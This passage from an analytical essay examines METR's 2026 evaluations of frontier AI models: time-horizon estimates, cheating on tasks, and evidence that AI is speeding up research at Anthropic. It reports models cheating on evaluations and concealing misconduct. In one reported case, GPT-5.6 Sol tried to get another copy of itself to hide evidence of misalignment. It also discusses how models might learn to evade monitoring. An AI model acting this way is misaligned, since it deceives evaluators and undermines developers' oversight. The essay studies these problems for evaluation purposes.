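The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. For Codex-Max, the same choice had changed the estimate by a factor of only 1.4. The upper end of the middle interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work, but the longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours.

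A made-up example shows how the same runs can produce such different estimates. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 20 and cheats in 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the cheating attempts are excluded, the rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%. On a curve as shallow as the one METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.6, these rates correspond to time horizons of about 4, 83 and 26 hours, respectively.

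METR wants to know how often the model would have succeeded if it had been unable to cheat. Counting the attempts in which it cheated as failures assumes that it would have failed them all, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have passed them all. Discarding them assumes that it would have succeeded as often as it did in its honest attempts, which is probably too generous because METR had found that agents often resort to deceptive or forbidden actions when a task is hard. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

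The true time horizon is therefore more likely to be near the lower two figures than near 270 hours, provided METR caught most of the cheating. But the standard figure of 11.3 hours is close to a lower limit, and METR needed an upper limit. The method had worked for Codex-Max because even the most generous treatment gave under four hours.

METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can also change how often a model cheats. The same model could therefore get a very different time horizon just because METR worded its instructions differently.

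METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

### Does METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol follow?

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It also believed that the model's capability for AI self-improvement fell short of "Critical", the highest level of danger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) goes further and puts the model below "High", a lower threshold.

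METR believed that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The argument also assumes, which METR did not state in its summary, that the best existing models could not fully automate AI research either.

The benchmark scores are the better of the two reasons. If GPT-5.6 Sol scores about as well as its rivals on many different tests, it is unlikely to have a huge hidden lead. But the scores came from OpenAI, and METR's summary doesn't name the benchmarks. Other benchmarks can also be too easy to separate the top models, or can reward cheating, so similar scores could hide a real difference.

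The trend is weaker evidence here than it was in November 2025, when METR measured a model and used the trend to project forward from that measurement. In June 2026, METR used the trend in place of a measurement. It was reasonable to expect the new model to land near the trend, because most do. But METR tests models partly to find the exceptions, and it can't find them by assuming that a model is on trend.

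There is decent evidence for the unstated premise. METR (2026) had published a short evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 17 days earlier. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR could not find an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks. Yet the model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably carry out frontier research projects of several weeks entirely by itself.

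METR also had evidence from a real research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to speed up the training of a small language model. People have found improvements of roughly 1% at an estimated cost of $2,500 each. The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computing each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found improvements of 1% to 1.5%. At their estimated rate, people would get about 4% for $10,000.

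METR used these results to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the cost above which an agent is more expensive than people for the same result. For the two newer models, it was in the low thousands of dollars. This measure avoids some problems with time horizons. Nobody has to decide how many hours a task takes, and the test has no fixed pass mark for models to outgrow, because an agent that does well can keep looking for improvements. However, it covers only one research problem, which is very easy to score.

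This evidence makes it very likely that METR was right about full automation. The best models were still clearly worse than people at parts of the work, and there was little sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of them. Later results also fit. Faisal reports a time horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra in November. Extrapolating back from that at the 3.6-month doubling time gives roughly 15 to 20 hours for a leading model in early summer, which is within the standard interval for GPT-5.6 Sol and far below 270 hours. This check is crude, since METR had changed its tasks by November and the calculation assumes steady growth.

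But full automation is much harder to reach than the tenfold speedup METR considered in 2025, because a model could make researchers ten times as fast while people still did part of the work. The same evidence is much less useful for judging whether a model could do that, and almost useless for judging whether it could double their speed. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers typically said that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR saw reasons to doubt that the effect was so large, but the answers of the 349 participants suggest that partial automation was already having an effect.

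METR was also somewhat reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misconduct fairly openly, and OpenAI caught this and told METR about it. In one incident, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that a company able to notice such behavior would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

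This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI's monitoring works to some extent, but clumsy misconduct is easier to catch than careful misconduct. METR acknowledged that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If either an increase or a decrease in misbehavior can be bad news, an evaluator has to find out why the behavior changed. METR said that a traditional test before release can't settle this, because finding the reason requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

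### What METR could learn from a short test

METR's next evaluations of Anthropic's models depended more on what the company told it. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's information and on knowledge of past trends. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of the team that tracks AI's effect on the company's research. METR complemented this with only a few tests of its own.

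In the Codex-Max report, METR started from its own measurement and used OpenAI's statements to rule out ways the measurement could be wrong. By September 2026, METR was mostly starting from the developer's figures and using a few independent tests to check them. Those tests can expose a large exaggeration or omission, but they can't check 212 scores. An evaluator that relies on a developer's figures also inherits any mistakes in them.

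METR used three of its own tasks for Mythos 5.1. Sunlight tests whether an agent can do open-ended research and write it up. Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun competition. Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) tests conceptual reasoning using a collection of rated arguments. Two of the three tasks go beyond programming, while TH1.1 hardly did.

METR's report on Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, used five tasks, including the speedrun and LMCA. METR called the evaluation preliminary.

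METR asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so, and the two questions need different evidence. Testing a model through an API, the connection that outside programmers use, can show whether it is good enough at research tasks to make a large difference, but not how fast Anthropic's research had been moving over the previous months. To answer the second question, METR would need dated records of the company's progress and a way to separate the effect of AI from the effect of more computing power.

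In Opus 5.5's system card, Anthropic judged the model to be at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 in AI research. Anthropic's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration", and it described the external test findings as consistent with that. But results on a few tasks could be consistent with anything from no speedup to more than a doubling.

METR finished its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23 and published them on November 9. METR (2026) believed the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. It based this mainly on a strong result in the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on information from Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

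### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR replaced its outgrown task suite on November 20, 2026. The new suite, TH2, adds tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. In their update, Kinniment and colleagues also present evidence about public models relevant to whether AI is speeding up AI research.

The newest models still fit an exponential trend. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon would be about 40 hours, a working week, which is more than twice the 16 hours at which METR had stopped trusting TH1.1. Extrapolating back from 40 hours at the new doubling time gives nine or ten hours for early April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. METR had estimated at least 16 hours for that model. Either Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, or the old suite had made the strongest models look somewhat better than they were.

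Adding longer tasks would let the suite measure longer time horizons, but timing people on them is very expensive. Getting three successful human attempts at each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours would require 3,600 hours of skilled work, even if nobody failed, compared with 2,529 hours for all the human attempts in the original study. An evaluator that can't afford that much work has to estimate the times instead. In METR's earlier data, 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of a task's true length, so a task rated at 40 hours might take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours.

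The separate tasks that require judgment matter more for assessing the risk that models will automate AI research. METR's time horizons come mostly from work that a program can check, and reinforcement learning has improved models most on that kind of work.

Models did poorly at designing AI evaluations and at rating philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble parts of METR's own work, and if models designed evaluations well, that would be a direct sign that they could take over some AI research.

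However, models are getting better at designing evaluations. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR rated the models of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar", while newer ones such as Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but a design could meet a minimum standard and still not be one METR would use.

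Models' poor judgment is a weak reason to expect the risk to stay low. METR's ratings of models on this task have risen from clearly inadequate to roughly adequate in about a year. The ratings are also categories rather than measurements in a unit such as hours, so METR can't calculate a doubling time or predict when models will produce evaluations that its staff would want. Matt Putz, who worked on the update at METR, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

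Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move toward more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

Two other organizations found a similar gap. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier and more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of general capability. METR, OpenAI and Epoch all judged the work against their own needs, which makes the tests realistic but hard for others to repeat.

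People disagree about whether the gap is a lasting limit on what models learn from checkable tasks or a delay, with performance on real work following the same curve some months or years behind. A lasting limit would keep people in charge of choosing research directions and judging results, which would restrict how much AI could speed up research, while a delay would only postpone the danger. METR's judgment tasks are too new to show which it is.

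### Evidence from inside Anthropic

On November 5, two weeks before the TH2 update, METR published evidence on how fast Anthropic as a whole was progressing, based on internal data that testing a single model could not provide. Anthropic shared measurements from several stages of training, the computing power it used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR also interviewed staff.

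METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the scores of unreleased models rule out a less alarming reading, in which capabilities jumped once when Mythos appeared and the pace was otherwise unchanged. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) Public models alone would allow that reading. According to Mowshowitz, the most recent scores of unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

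A test at release could easily miss such a change, because it measures one model's capability, not the company's rate of progress. Suppose time horizons normally double every four months and a company releases a new model two months after its last. The new model's time horizon should be 1.4 times its predecessor's. If the company is progressing twice as fast, the ratio should be 2. METR's confidence intervals are too wide to distinguish the two cases from a single release.

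The difference should be obvious over a full year, because the time horizon would grow 64-fold instead of eightfold. But the latest doubling time on METR's public chart is 3.6 months, only a little shorter than the four months on the earlier chart. The acceleration had therefore not shown up clearly in the measure METR is best known for. The finding about Anthropic could still be right, because the chart includes other companies and leaves out unreleased models.

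The finding also seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement in September that it saw no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI, but both can be true. If AI made progress 1.5 times as fast and other causes, such as more computing power, increased that pace by a third, progress would double. AI would account for most of the change but wouldn't have doubled the pace by itself. Mowshowitz recalls that the Opus 5.5 system card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

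Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thought the assessment showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Anthropic had told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models more than anything it had observed in current ones.

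Outsiders can check much less of this assessment than of a time horizon. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence could support several interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Even the low end of the range, 1.3 times, would be a real acceleration, though far less dramatic than a doubling.

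One of the models in the November assessment, "Model 3 Early", is the version of Mythos 5.2 that METR had already tested through an API in September. In its summary of that test, METR refers readers to the assessment for its broader view of how far AI has automated research at Anthropic.
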